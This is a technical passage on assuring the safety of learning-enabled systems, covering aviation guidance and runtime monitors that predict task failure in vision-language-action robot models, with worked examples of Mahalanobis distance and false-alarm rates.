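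In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how an operator will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The paper offers these questions for early discussions and sets no required detection rate or maximum delay. A yearly review of flight data could reveal declining performance, but only an onboard monitor can respond to a shadow that appears during taxiing.

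*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into requirements for the network and its data, so developers still have to work out the technical details. SYSAI offers one method for this, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a statistically estimated boundary is good enough.

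### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models pose the same problem on a larger scale. They receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output a robot's movements. The possible inputs include any household scene and any sentence, so engineers can't list the permitted conditions as they can for a runway.

The size of such models is another obstacle. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues thought traditional verification was unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. They proposed statistical guarantees instead, such as a high probability of running for the next hour without failure. The tools that Kaulen and colleagues tested have since handled one network of that size, but only for small changes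 to individual images.

Recent monitors for these robots therefore try to predict whether a task will fail. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two inexpensive signals and needs no examples of failure. The first measures how unusual the model's internal features are. If h is the list of features for the current input, μ their average in the training data and Σ a matrix of how they vary together, the squared distance is

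D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This measure accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1, a deviation of 1 is unremarkable in the first but is ten standard deviations in the second. Unlike the aircraft's clock, the measure could in principle react to any unfamiliar scene. However, an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, and a robot can drop a cup in a familiar one.

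The second signal is erratic behaviour. Many of these models plan several movements at once, carry out some of them and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If, for a given moment, one plan moves the hand left and the next moves it right, something may be wrong. The comparison uses movements the model has already computed, but it does not work for OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why its detector was slightly worse than another method at identifying failed OpenVLA runs, although the detector did best on two other models.

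Other monitors learn from failed runs, and they differ in how much of each run must be labelled. FailureSpot needs labels for only 15 per cent of the time steps. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) needs only the outcome of each run, not the moment of failure, and learns which movements distinguish failures from successes. This small detector was 13.1 per cent more accurate than a monitor that uses a separate vision-language model, and over 2,000 times as fast.

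The alarms often come early enough to be useful. *SAFE* (2025) compared its alarms with when people judged that a robot had failed or needed help. It detected failures with high accuracy early in the runs, potentially before they happened. SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, and making the threshold stricter trades accuracy against speed. Hide-and-Seek raised alarms close to the moment of failure. FailureSpot, at its most accurate setting, raised them before the average moment of failure.

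An average can hide late alarms, though. Suppose one robot fails after 10 seconds and another after 20, and their alarms come after 2 and 22 seconds. The average alarm comes at 12 seconds, before the average failure at 15, but the second alarm comes after the robot has already failed. A designer who wants to prevent damage needs to know what share of failures the monitor detects early enough to stop the arm.

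*Progress Probes P²* (2026) compares monitors on 600 robot runs and finds that those using the model's internal features perform best. It measures how many failures each monitor catches when 5 per cent of successful runs cause a false alarm, and what fraction of a run has passed when the monitor detects the failure. Whether a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails in 1 per cent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 per cent of the failures, 1,000 tasks produce 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If it fails in 30 per cent of tasks, the same monitor produces 240 correct alarms and 35 false ones.

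These monitors also predict task failure, which is different from danger. If a robot puts the cup on the shelf but knocks over a glass on the way, it has still completed its task, so a detector trained on task outcomes isn't trained to flag the accident. A robot that stops short of the cup has failed, but without harming anyone. Preventing collisions needs a separate check based on the arm's position and surroundings. The reachability methods used on the racing car are better suited to this than a prediction of success.
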